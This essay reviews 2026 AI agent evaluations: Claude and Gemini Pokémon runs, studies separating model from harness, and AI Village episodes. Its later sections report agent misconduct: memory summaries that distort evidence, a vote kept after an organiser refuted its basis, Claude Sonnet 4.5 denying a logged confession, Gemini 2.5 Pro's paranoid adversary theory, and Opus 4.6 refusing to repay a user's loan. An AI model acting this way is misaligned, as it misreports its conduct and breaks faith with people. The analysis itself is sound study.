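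Opus 4.7 was lucky not to have the move Dig, which Claude 3.7 had used over and over to escape from Mt. Moon. Dig could have caused more trouble in Victory Road, where leaving the cave also resets the boulders. By the time Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, its team was full and none of its Pokémon could learn the move. It later threw the item away to make room in its bag.

Viewers disagreed about how much this mattered. One saw Dig as a reliable way for Claude to destroy its own progress. Another thought it would only have wasted time, because Opus 4.7 had written down its solutions and could repeat them quickly, as it did several times when it did not need to. The second view is more convincing for puzzles Opus 4.7 had already solved, but a return to the entrance might have set it back considerably while it was still looking for a solution.

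The harness's effect is harder to judge. The author doubts that saved screenshots were decisive, and Opus 4.7 saw the switches without the zoom tool. One commenter thought the longer button sequences had a larger effect, because every wild Pokémon in Victory Road interrupts the puzzle, and running away in fewer steps leaves more of the puzzle in the context window. This is plausible, but nobody measured the effect.

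Running Opus 4.6 in the new harness would have helped separate these causes, but nobody reported doing so. On the available evidence, Opus 4.7 probably finished because it recognised the switches, while the button sequences and the absence of Dig shortened the run. So the model probably contributed more than the harness at this last obstacle, but a single run cannot rule out that Opus 4.6 would also have got through with the new tools and a few more weeks.

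The author does not consider Opus 4.7 a large advance on its predecessors, and *On Getting Unstuck* likewise describes steady gains in memory, spatial reasoning and focus. A small gain can still decide whether a model finishes, because it has to get past every obstacle. There is a time limit in practice too, since the stream restarts when a new model arrives. Suppose that a model must pass six hard places and has the same independent chance of passing each one in time:

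P(finishing) = p⁶

If p is 80%, the model finishes about 26% of the time. If p is 95%, it finishes about 74% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how getting somewhat better at each obstacle could make a model that would probably fail likely to finish.

### Can step counts be compared?

Charts of these runs plot progress against steps, and several viewers objected to comparing Opus 4.7 with the other models by steps. Opus 4.7 could press more buttons in one step, so it could take fewer steps without playing any better. For example, if it pressed twice as many buttons per step and used 40% fewer steps, it would still have pressed 20% more buttons in total (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). One commenter suspected that Opus 4.7 would be slower than Opus 4.6 when measured by button presses.

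That commenter also pointed out that Hershey presumably allowed longer sequences because the new model could use them well. An older model with the same freedom might have made longer sequences of mistakes. Planning six presses instead of three is a real improvement, so counting presses alone would leave out part of what changed.

A chart with the milestones in a fixed order also hides how often Opus 4.7 switched between parts of the game that players can complete in either order. The same commenter plotted when each run entered and left each dungeon, and found that Opus 4.7 did many more other tasks between entering and leaving.

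The length of Opus 4.7's run is uncertain. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) puts it at about 112,000 steps, which is also the figure for Opus 4.5's time in the Cinnabar Mansion alone. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have attached the number to the wrong run.

The step counts for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are easier to compare because the known increase in presses per step came later. But Silph Co. and the mansion account for about 162,000 of Opus 4.5's 230,000 steps, or 70%. Without them, it would have needed at most 68,000 steps to reach Victory Road, and Opus 4.6 would have been roughly twice as fast instead of seven times. Opus 4.6 deserves credit for handling both buildings better, but a second run of Opus 4.5 might have found the Card Key in a day. Opus 4.7's win is stronger evidence of improvement than any of the step counts, because finishing the game does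 not depend on how a step is defined.

### Had the models read the walkthrough?

*Pokémon Red* is one of the most thoroughly documented games on the internet, and language models have evidently been trained on many guides to it. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* gives this as one reason the game was never an ideal test. Its author believes the first Gemini run got far ahead of an early Claude model simply because Gemini recalled that the way out of Cerulean City was past a tree on the east side. Later Claude models also had this information, along with the order of the story and the rough locations of important items and cave exits.

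Telling a model to ignore what it knows about the game does not guarantee that it discovers the story as it plays. In July 2026, a developer told a later model, Claude Fable 5, to trust only the screen and its notes. The developer reports in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that the model still wrote down an early errand, including where to go and whom to talk to, 141 turns before the game gave it the parcel involved. Claude's original prompt on the stream contained a similar reminder, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon*.

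One reply is that a model can know the story without knowing how to carry it out. The models apparently remembered little or nothing about how to solve individual puzzles. Some Claude models knew that the key in Silph Co. was on the fifth floor (the post calls it the Secret Key, but that is the key in the Cinnabar Mansion). This would not help Opus 4.5 while it was ignoring items on the ground. Remembered facts could also mislead a model, as the colour of the shop roofs did in Cerulean City.

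The reply is strong for Victory Road and the mansion, where the models failed at seeing, keeping track of changes and planning moves, but weaker for the stages between them. When Claude left the Safari Zone without the Gold Teeth and later realised it had to go back, it already knew about the trade, which a person new to the game would have had to learn by exploring. The streams therefore give fairly good evidence about whether a model can carry out a long plan it partly remembers, but poor evidence about how it would manage in an unfamiliar game.

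Another possibility is that Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon after the stream became popular. A reader suggested this in the comments. Another replied that Anthropic would have done so earlier if it had wanted to, and that the improvement looked no different from previous ones. Neither had direct evidence, but Opus 4.7's mistakes in Silph Co. and Rock Tunnel suggest that any such training was not very thorough.

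### What forecasters expected

Metaculus, a forecasting website, opened a question about the Claude stream on 11 March 2025. One copy of Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) shows a median forecast of 13 July 2025 and a 4.9% chance that Claude would still be playing after 2025. Claude beat the game ten months after the median date.

Only five people had contributed to that forecast. Another copy of the question on Metaculus, presumably later because it lists eight forecasters, gives an estimate beyond 31 December 2025, meaning the group put the chance of a win that year below 50%. The group was right, but its estimate didn't indicate when Claude would win because the question's range ended with 2025.

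A forecaster commenting on *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* accepted some of the blame for the optimism of 2025, having regularly told the other forecasters how the stream was going and how to interpret it. In such a small group, one enthusiastic viewer can shift the median, and several similar forecasts may all reflect that viewer's opinion.

The same commenter thought the group did much better on a new question for 2026. Since February, it had mostly expected a win in May or June. Forecasting was easier by then because Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road early in its run, so forecasters could soon see that only that cave and the final battles remained. They mainly had to guess whether that model or the next would solve the cave's boulder puzzles. In March 2025, they had to allow for obstacles that no Claude model had yet reached, including an office tower where Opus 4.5 would be stuck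 for weeks because of a key on the floor.

*Hurtling through 2026* scores its author's broader forecast from January, which gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year, an AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no more help than Claude's harness provided. In August, the author judged that this had already happened. The author's better evidence is that Claude Fable 5 finished *FireRed* in June in about 50 hours, using what Anthropic describes as vision alone. Opus 4.7's win alone would not justify the judgement, because Claude took far longer than a child would.

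## Runs that separate the model from its harness, 2026

When Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, it had better vision than Opus 4.6, but it also had new tools, so it was unclear how much the model contributed and how much the software around it did. Gemini's lead over Claude in 2025 had raised the same question. Because a completed game reflects both, a researcher who wants to separate their effects has to change one and keep the other fixed.

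In 2026, several people tried to separate the effects of the model from those of its harness. Some ran different models in one harness, or one model in different harnesses. Others removed help to see whether a model could still finish.

### The PokéAgent benchmark

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic attempt to separate the model from its harness. They argue that nobody can fairly compare the 2025 streams, because the developers used different games, harnesses and definitions of a step. Their benchmark, PokéAgent, gives every agent the same task and describes the harness separately from the model. More than 100 teams entered its competition in the second half of 2025.

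In one part of the benchmark, agents battle each other, and in the other they race through the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, a later game set in a different region. The agent has to pass 15 milestones, ending with beating Roxanne, the first gym leader. The race covers only a small part of the game, but it is practical for researchers to repeat.

The emulator keeps running while the model thinks, whereas the streams froze the game between actions. A model that reasons at length therefore loses time even if it plays well.

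The researchers describe each harness by what the model sees, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets on its decisions and any extra training. They applied this scheme to the streams as they were in about mid-2025:

| System | What the model receives | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude stream | Screenshot, location, walkable squares, team | Route-finder, knowledge base | Summaries in files, knowledge base |
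| GPT stream | Screenshot, location, team, money, tile colours | Buttons, a minimap the model builds itself | List of goals, notepad |
| Gemini stream | Screenshot, positions of objects, tile types, walkable squares | Running code, tools the model makes, pathfinder | Notepad, map markers, text map |
| Coding agents | Screenshot, map, team, bag | Buttons, game data, route-finder | Context window |
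| PokéAgent | Screenshot, map, team, bag | Route-finder, memory, progress summaries, reflection | Knowledge base, recent actions |

None of these systems gave its model extra training on the game.

Karten and colleagues set out to record harnesses, but their account of feedback contains a mistake. They describe the streams as simple loops with no mechanism for evaluating the agent's decisions, and they credit their own project with introducing self-reflection. A second Claude was already reviewing the notes on the Claude stream in early 2025, and Guidance Gemini was criticising Gemini's play that spring, before the competition opened in July.

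### Five models in one harness

In the researchers' own harness, a central model plans the route and hands jobs such as battles and gym puzzles to other instances. One instance checks whether the agent has completed an objective before it moves on. Such a check might have stopped Claude 3.7 from deleting its notes on Mt. Moon.

The researchers ran five recent models in this harness. The table compares two of them with people and with competition entries:

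| Player | Time to beat Roxanne |
|---|---|
| Fastest human speedrunner tested | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, competition winner | 40 minutes |
| Hamburg PokéRunners, second place | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Anthonys, the fastest entry with a language model playing | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Deepest, using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the researchers' harness | about 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
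| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the researchers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

Heatz and the Hamburg team trained neural networks to play by reinforcement learning. Heatz had first used a language model to divide the route into smaller goals and write a program for each.

Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 had the same harness, so the large gap between them must come from the models and how fast each company's servers ran them. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro despite taking more actions, so speed mattered. GPT-5.2 came between the Gemini models and Sonnet 4.5 in both time and cost.

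A single run can also be misleading. Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest. Depending on which of the two they saw, someone might have concluded that it took less than three times as long as Gemini 3 Flash or almost nine times as long.

Changing the harness had an even larger effect. Karten and colleagues report that models with no harness completed effectively none of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. The general coding tools Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also struggled, even with a route-finder. The agents made false assumptions about their progress and lost track of what came next. Models from the same companies could finish with the specialised harness.

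A good harness could make up for an older model. Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash and finished about 20 minutes faster than Gemini 3 Flash's average in the researchers' harness. It took 649 actions, the fewest of the six teams that finished. Deepest's harness built its map only from squares the agent had seen, but it also supplied a guidebook to the milestones and pictures of the destination buildings. The guidebook recommended Mudkip, a water Pokémon, because Roxanne uses rock Pokémon. Deepest's time may come from one good run, so the comparison is only suggestive.

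When the researchers let their agent consult Pokémon wikis, it sometimes played worse, because it found contradictory advice or instructions for a different version of the game. They left wikis out of the harness they used for the comparison.

Karten and colleagues acknowledge that their results measure the model and harness together, so the comparison cannot rank the models independently of this harness. A harness may suit one family of models better than another, as the developer in *Research Notes* found when adapting one harness to Claude, Gemini and o3. Google provided computing support for PokéAgent, so the researchers may have done much of their testing with Gemini. Repeating the comparison in a second, independently written harness would show whether the ranking stays the same.

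### Why the credit does not divide neatly

The researchers used battle results to estimate each agent's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google, scored 29% without a harness and 53% with one that looked several moves ahead. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model, scored 71% without a harness. Adding the harness to Gemma therefore raised the score by 24 percentage points, while replacing Gemma with Gemini, without a harness, raised it by 42.

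Whether the harness is worth 24 points in general depends on how much it helps Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model. If Gemini 3 Flash scored 95% with the harness, both models would gain 24 points. If it scored 73%, it would gain only two points, because it could already do most of what the harness does. The share of the result due to the harness would then depend on the model.

A better model can also benefit more from the same help. Notes, for example, are useful only to a model that writes good ones and consults them. Anthropic reports that giving Claude Fable 5 files for notes improved its play in *Slay the Spire*, a card game, three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

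The model and its harness are even harder to separate when the model writes the harness. *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton thesis, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in five different harnesses for 24 hours each on the PokéAgent race. Some of these harnesses let the model build and revise its own tools, skills and helper agents during the run. They matched or exceeded the efficiency of an expert-designed harness through about 80% of the benchmark.

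Reusing a harness that the model had already built made the early game up to 20% faster. But when the model could no longer revise that harness, it performed worse in the harder parts, evidently because the tools that worked at the start were not enough later on.

When an agent builds its own harness, the harness contributes a great deal to the run, but a weaker model may be unable to build an effective one. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises work by Karten and others in which an agent started from scratch and built a harness that closed most of the gap to the experts' version. Flash-Lite, a smaller Gemini model, stalled at less than 20%.

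### Gemini with less help

On the Gemini stream, Joel Zhang responded to criticism of his elaborate harness by gradually weakening it. Gemini 3 Pro had already beaten *Pokémon Crystal* in 17 days when he raced it against Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Quantum Zeitgeist. Karten and colleagues also mention that Gemini 3 Pro completed a game in 173 hours, or just over a week, but don't name the game. The large time difference suggests this was another run. Without knowing the game and the harness, we can't tell whether the shorter time reflects better play.

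Gemini's run on *Pokémon Blue* in about March 2026 is more informative. Zhang removed the text map, the ready-made pathfinder, the boulder puzzle strategist and the data showing which squares the character could walk on, and Gemini still finished the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished it in 2025 with much of this help, so nobody knew whether a Gemini model could do without it.

The 2026 run shows that a newer model could succeed in this harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro might also have succeeded, since Zhang had added some of that model's aids to get it past particular obstacles more quickly.

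Gemini could still write and run its own Python programs to find routes. A short program can search a maze far more reliably than a model reasoning through each move. But Gemini had to identify when a program would help, write it correctly and work out which squares were passable. The routes were therefore more the model's own work than if Zhang had supplied a pathfinder, although a person playing on a Game Boy can't run a program to find a route.

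Gemini's harness was not strictly weaker than Claude's, because Gemini's programs could plan routes beyond the visible screen, which Claude's navigator could not do.

### Claude Fable 5 and *FireRed*

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, the 2004 remake of *Pokémon Red*, with "a minimal, vision-only harness". A time-lapse video shows the whole run. According to its caption, Claude used raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game.

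Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* contrasts this with the overlay that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed on the first stream. But *FireRed* also has a larger and more detailed picture than *Red*, the game on that stream, so some objects may be easier to recognise.

The fairer comparison is with other Claude models on *FireRed*. According to Anthropic, they struggled even when their harnesses gave them additional tools. If so, extra help cannot explain why Fable 5 succeeded where they had not. But the announcement does not specify which models these were or how far they got. It also omits the number of steps and attempts in Fable 5's run and what the run cost, and Anthropic did not publish the harness.

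The result is more credible because OpenAI reported a similar one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Newer models partly explain why these runs seem to contradict the PokéAgent finding that models cannot progress without a harness, but the runs also used a minimal harness, which is very different from none. Karten and colleagues divide the work of a successful harness into perception, memory, planning and action. A vision-only harness leaves perception and planning to the model, but must still provide memory and a way to press buttons.

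### A replication up to the first badge

In July 2026, an independent developer tried to reproduce Fable 5's run and published the code, the complete logs and every screenshot the model received. According to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the developer had first examined nine other public Pokémon harnesses. Only one gave the model only screenshots, and it had no memory, so it stopped after 100 turns. In another, the screenshot never reached the model.

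The replication gave Fable 5 very little:

- At each turn, the model received one enlarged screenshot and its own notes.
- It had one tool for pressing buttons and another for rewriting the notes.
- Every 20 turns, the model summarised its recent play, and the summary replaced the earlier history, including the screenshots.
- The prompt, of about 350 words, told it to trust the screen and its notes over its memories of Pokémon.

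There was no map, walkthrough, critic or route-finder. The game was a Chinese fan translation, which the developer happened to own.

The prompt still contained advice based on other models' failures. In an earlier test, a small model had written in its notes that it could not move in any direction, and it relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns. The developer therefore told Fable 5 that its notes were past guesses and that it should retest any claim that the game had frozen. This is general advice about handling false notes, but it still counts as help.

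Fable 5 beat Brock, the first gym leader, after 1,785 turns and $65.40. When it reached the developer's limit of 2,000 turns, it was on the road to Mt. Moon with three Pokémon, and the run had cost $73.50. Its notes worked well. Early on, it bumped into a ledge, found a gap and wrote down that the character can only jump down ledges, and it never tried to climb one again.

The developer claims to have made the conditions harsher than Anthropic's wherever the announcement was unclear, partly by letting the game run while the model was thinking. But the emulator probably stopped between turns, as on the streams. The game's clock advanced only 19 minutes during a session of about six and three-quarter hours, and according to the prompt, the game moved forward only when the model acted. The pauses would have made little difference to the play, because the opening of *FireRed* rarely requires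 quick reactions.

The run ended just before Mt. Moon, where Claude 3.7 had spent days, and well before the switches and boulders that stopped later Claude models for months. It therefore does not support the developer's further claim that finishing the game at this pace depends on budget rather than ability.

Even the cost of a full run is uncertain. The developer compares the 19 minutes on the game's clock with a human playthrough of about 25 hours, and predicts tens of thousands of turns and a cost in the low thousands of dollars. The same figures actually give:

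25 hours ÷ 19 minutes ≈ 79

79 × 2,000 turns ≈ 158,000 turns, or about $5,800

Multiplying the turns and cost of the first badge by eight gives only about 14,000 turns and $520. *Hurtling through 2026* puts Anthropic's own run at about 50 hours, which would be roughly 15,000 turns at the replication's pace. This is close to the lower estimate, but Anthropic's harness may have run at a very different speed.

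### What Fable 5 already knew

The developer was ready to publish the run as a straightforward success before reading the model's reasoning, which showed that Fable 5 anticipated the story. After choosing Bulbasaur, it wrote that its rival was about to pick Charmander and challenge it. It planned the errand for Oak's Parcel long before the item appeared. On the way to Mt. Moon, it recognised an opponent from his opening line and tried to remember which Pokémon he had.

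Fable 5 also used the English names of places and people throughout its notes, although the screen showed them in Chinese. This is weaker evidence, because a model could translate the names without remembering the route. The parcel is much harder to explain as translation, because nothing on the screen had mentioned it.

The developer concludes that Fable 5 was following a remembered walkthrough and using its vision to carry it out. Memory could explain the overall plan, such as knowing that the parcel is in Viridian City, but the model still needed vision to see where the character was standing and which squares were blocked. The run is still good evidence that Fable 5 could navigate from images, though poor evidence that it could work out an unfamiliar game.

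For comparison, the developer ran Fable 5 on a Chinese version of *Pokémon Crystal* in the same harness. In 763 turns, including restarts from the beginning, it tried and failed three times to cross Route 29, the first road in the game. It understood how the ledges worked and tested the gaps methodically. In *FireRed*, it had visited two towns and delivered the parcel by turn 278.

The developer attributes the difference to how precisely the model remembered each game. In *Crystal*, it knew the next town and errand but apparently not the details. This explanation could be right, but *Crystal* also has an older, lower-resolution picture and a different map, so its first road may have been harder to see or cross. Fable 5 might also have got through with more time, since the test ended when the developer's credits ran out.

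A better test would keep *FireRed*'s graphics and rules but rearrange its roads and buildings. A model that relied mainly on vision should adapt after some exploration, while one that relied on memory should keep looking for places in their old locations. The developer planned to run Fable 5 on a map it could not have memorised. Several attempts on both the original and altered maps would be more convincing than one on each.

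### Jev chooses from a list

By contrast, Jev's run on *Pokémon Red* in September 2026 relied much more on the surrounding software. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that Jev finished the game in under a week. Jev, which is not a language model, picks from a list of options, and Claude Opus 5 coached it when it reached dead ends.

Christian Mathiesen acknowledges on the project's website, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line also advertises his company, which sells an assistant that guides people through software, but the guide was an important advantage. Claude 3.7 and Opus 4.5 spent much of their time on the Claude stream trying to work out where to go.

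Giving a model a list of options also helps it. A model that controls the buttons has to recognise the situation and work out a useful action, and software that offers a few sensible actions has already done part of that work. In a game that cannot be lost, even a poor choice from a good list may eventually lead to progress.

Jev's time therefore cannot show that it plays better than the language models that took months. To measure Jev's contribution, Mathiesen could replace it with a program that picks at random from the same lists, while keeping the guide and the coaching. If that program also finished, Jev's skill would matter mainly for speed. Having Jev press the buttons directly, without a guide, would test more of what the Claude and Gemini models had to do.

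The most recent comparison between language models is *SpeedrunBench*, published in October 2026. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 reached the first badge, but Kimi K3 got no further than receiving the Pokédex, the device that records the player's Pokémon, from Professor Oak. In another part of the benchmark, agents could start from a recorded route and try to improve it. The weaker agents needed the recording to reach the goal, but the agents that could reach it without a recording finished well ahead of the runs that started from one.

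All four models were released before September 2026. These records include no playthrough by a language model released since then, although one may exist elsewhere.

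## The AI Village in 2026

The AI Village's organisers also tried to find out how much their software affected the agents. They kept one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in the Village's own harness and added a second in a harness based on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Binksmith reports that the team noticed no major difference in competence over four months. Nobody scored the two copies on the same tasks, so the comparison could reveal only a large difference. The result still makes it less likely that the Village's harness was seriously limiting its agents.

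The Village grew quickly in 2026. In mid-June, it had more than 15 agents, which worked four hours each weekday and cost about $10,000 a month. By early July, they worked from 9 am to 5 pm Pacific time, according to the project's newsletter, AI Village. In late August, the main group had 27 agents, each running a different model, and another 11 were in a side village where people could join in. Kozobarich also reports 27 agents and an eight-hour day in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

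The organisers usually divide the agents between two chat rooms. One has the strongest model from each leading company and the best open-source model, and the other has the rest. Agents now need approval before they contact people or post on websites meant for people. The organisers approve a message only if they expect it to be of substantial value to the recipient, because agents had often overestimated that value or ignored it.

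One of the year's goals was a contest to report breaking news. Claude Opus 4.6 won it after joining on the last day, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile written by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Agents also organised a park cleanup in the Bronx that collected 180 gallons of litter. From early July to early November, each agent had its own long-term role, such as forecaster or novelist. On 11 November, the agents began a joint census of the world's AI agents.

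### A second fundraiser raises less

In spring 2026, the organisers repeated the Village's first goal, raising money for charity. They wanted to run the latest models for about as many hours as in 2025 and see what the agents could do without human help.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Four at a time, with several replacements | Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, a Claude Opus model, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with Kimi K2.6 joining near the end |
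| Running time | 66 hours over 38 days | A similar number of hours planned |
| People in the chat | Yes | No |
| Contact with strangers | Agents emailed and posted freely | Rules against unsolicited contact |
| Charity | Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |

The 2026 agents raised about a quarter as much but made better things. Tekofsky lists several websites, a promotional video and a trivia quiz about the Village.

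They were much worse at reaching people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 barely got ten. The agents had spent the previous week talking to AI agents outside the Village, and they then directed most of their fundraising at other AIs too. Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments.

Tekofsky's main explanation is that people were less excited to follow along. Viewers, the main donors in 2025, could no longer chat with the agents. People had also become familiar with agents through their work, so a fundraiser run by AI was less novel.

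Kozobarich also points to the agents' own choices. The agents worried that nobody would trust a campaign run by AI, and adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians." They then put more effort into helping donors check where the money went than into finding donors. The rules against contacting strangers made outreach harder, and the agents hesitated to open social media accounts.

Since so much else changed, the lower total is very weak evidence about capability. The amount raised is the number of people reached, multiplied by the share who give and the average gift. If better websites had doubled the share of visitors who gave, but the agents had reached only an eighth as many people, the total would still have fallen to a quarter:

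2 × 1/8 = 1/4

The result suggests that better websites could not make up for a lost audience. To compare the agents' skill, the organisers would have to send similar groups of strangers to both campaigns and count the donations. That test would still not measure the ability to find an audience, which is a large part of fundraising.

### How a note loses its evidence

During the fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 kept a long list of discussion threads that it believed it had to avoid. Tekofsky traced the list back to a harmless observation:

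1. Gemini 3.1 saw that agents on social sites for AIs were mostly talking to themselves in circles.
2. It saved the identifying numbers of those threads so that it wouldn't post there aimlessly.
3. When it later shortened its memory, it rewrote the reason. It now had to avoid the threads to prevent "context collapse within the simulation".

Kozobarich explains that this can happen to any agent whose memory consists of summaries. During a session, the agent can compare what it believes with the record of its actions. After it has summarised the session, its notes may say only that it checked a document thoroughly, without recording how it checked, what it skipped or how sure it was. An agent that is short of space tends to keep what looks useful and drop the explanation, as with o3's invented usernames.

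Small losses add up over many rewrites. If an agent kept a conclusion in 99% of rewrites but kept the doubts attached to it in only 80%, then after ten rewrites:

Chance that the conclusion survives = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Chance that the doubts survive = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

The percentages are invented, but the same thing happens whenever agents drop doubts more readily than conclusions.

Other agents then accept the conclusion, as they did with o3's mailing list, and their agreement can look like independent confirmation. Kozobarich cites an experiment on what its researchers called the Mandela effect. AI agents in the experiment received persuasive false evidence during a group discussion and later treated the falsehoods as their own memories.

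In March 2026, the agents were building a role-playing game together, and each day they secretly rolled a virtual die. Any agent that rolled a one had to smuggle a reference to an egg into the code, and the others could vote out anyone they suspected. They voted out the Claude Code copy of Opus 4.5 after it had a technical failure. The next day, an organiser confirmed that the failure was real, but the agents let their vote stand. One agent recorded in its memory that the copy had been "falsely claiming platform issues", an accusation the organiser had refuted.

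Keeping the evidence did not always help either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Opus 4.6 produced the time-stamped log, but Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and the agent that first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

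Agents can also look up the past with a search tool that gives another AI the chat transcript for a chosen period and returns that AI's answer. Kozobarich finds that they do not routinely use it. They write histories and lists of lessons but do not consult them. Opus 4.6 built an archive of 44,363 "chambers" to preserve the Village's memories, but the organisers found many of those memories distorted or missing.

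### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "hostile adversary"

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook its own misclicks for bugs and published a plea for help as a trapped AI. By June 2026, it had concluded that someone was causing the bugs. In its "Hostile Environment Manifesto", it claimed "irrefutable proof" of an intelligent adversary working through its computer.

The agents' goal in mid-June was to play text adventure games. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini recorded no completed games that week and 58 hostile attacks. It then tried to install Hyphanet, a network designed to resist censorship, to publish a manifesto. It took its trouble installing the software as further evidence of a "Total System Lockdown" and kept repeating the phrase "The watch is unbroken."

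On 22 June, Tekofsky asked all the other agents to help Gemini and allowed them to control its computer if it agreed. She told them to remain true to what they thought was logical and real. Gemini wanted help breaking through the blockade. It had treated failed connections as evidence of the adversary, and it now treated a successful one the same way. When its web search for a program to control its firewall returned results, it reasoned that the adversary filtered by keyword and that the search had been specific enough to get through.

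Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 suggested that Gemini might be wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the language of therapy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it bluntly that there was no siege. GPT-5.2 was willing to watch but refused to touch the firewall. Opus 4.8 noticed that everyone was crowding Gemini and proposed that they wait for a reply.

They then got Gemini to look at evidence that could count against its theory:

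| Check | Result | What it says about a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 looked at the connections the firewall was blocking | They were incoming connections to ports 21, 22 and 113 | Ordinary firewall behaviour, and irrelevant to whether Gemini could reach the internet |
| GPT-5.4 opened the Hyphanet download page | The page loaded | Strong evidence against a block on Hyphanet |
| Gemini fetched a web page with curl, a typed command | It worked | Strong evidence against a general block |
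| Gemini simulated installing software with apt-get | It reported no network errors | Weak evidence, because a simulation normally uses package lists already on the computer |

Gemini concluded that the tests had "conclusively" disproved its theory and formally withdrew it. It relied partly on the simulated installation, which would probably have succeeded without any connection. Its real downloads later that day were better evidence against the theory.

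A rough calculation shows why a couple of real tests were worth more than 58 reports of attacks. Suppose Gemini was 95% sure of a blockade, so that the odds in favour were 19 to 1. Suppose also that a network test would succeed 5% of the time under a blockade and 99% of the time without one. Each success then multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.05:

After one success: 19 × 0.05 ≈ 1 to 1, or about 50%

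After two: 1 × 0.05 ≈ 1 to 20, or about 5%

A button that does nothing changes the odds much less, because Gemini often misclicks and would see such failures with or without an adversary. It could see any number of them without learning whether the adversary existed.

According to AI Village, Gemini took nine minutes to change its mind. AI Digest reports that the episode took about three hours in total, including getting Hyphanet running and publishing "A New Doctrine", Gemini's account of its retraction. Several agents slowed the installation by typing into the same window at once.

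The conversation shows that agents can talk another agent out of a false belief as well as into one, but the organisers helped by diagnosing the problem beforehand, telling everyone that Gemini was struggling and clearing a day for it. Some of the agents' suggestions were unhelpful. DeepSeek-V3.2 offered its educational games about censorship around 40 times and proposed writing Gemini a manifesto about "The Unbroken Watch", until Sonnet 4.6 objected.

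### Whether the recovery lasted

A week later, AI Village found the correction still in Gemini's memory. Gemini had gone back to pursuing the Village's goals, although it was no better at them, and it was again blaming bugs instead of an enemy.

AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile by Claude Sonnet 5.5 that runs into late November, reports that the retraction "didn't hold for long". It doesn't date a relapse or describe a second manifesto, so it is unclear whether Gemini again believed in an adversary or only in broken tools. Gemini did keep blaming its surroundings. It twice misread a list and announced that all its code repositories had vanished. During the census, it reported that the project's search and filters were "completely broken", then admitted that its test was flawed.

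Gemini had spent the intervening months writing. It passed 3,000 chapters of serial fiction by mid-October and 4,400 poems by early November, while Opus 4.8 corrected and published its work. Gemini could paste its text into the chat, so it had fewer chances to misclick and fewer failures to explain. The new role may have helped it more than the conversation in June did. On the census, which required it to follow precise instructions about other agents' code, it approved work it had not been assigned, and each time GPT-6 Astra told it to stop, it promised to.

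### The unpaid loan

In August, the agents that had corrected Gemini added to a different false story. Opus 4.6's role was to earn as much mana (Ṁ) as it could on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet this play money on future events. It borrowed Ṁ5,000 from a user called Bayesian, with Opus 4.5 relaying the messages, and bet heavily on the tennis player Jannik Sinner. It then realised that it had hallucinated two Grand Slam titles for him.

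An outside viewer reconstructed what happened next from the Village's recordings. According to floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, the main events were:

- At 11:51 am on 6 August, Opus 4.6 reasoned that the loan was due the next day and that it should seriously consider selling its Sinner bets, even at a loss.
- At about 1:55 pm, someone broke into its Manifold account and sent most of its available mana away.
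- At 2:24 pm, Opus 4.5 relayed a request to send everything left to Bayesian. Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed message.
- At 3:24 pm, GLM-5.2, whose role was to look after the agents' wellbeing, announced a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign".
- At 3:57 pm, Opus 4.6 rewrote a reminder in its notes to ignore spam, which now read "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign".
- At 12:07 pm on 7 August, Opus 4.6 declared that it would not repay the loan, even if someone gave it the full amount.

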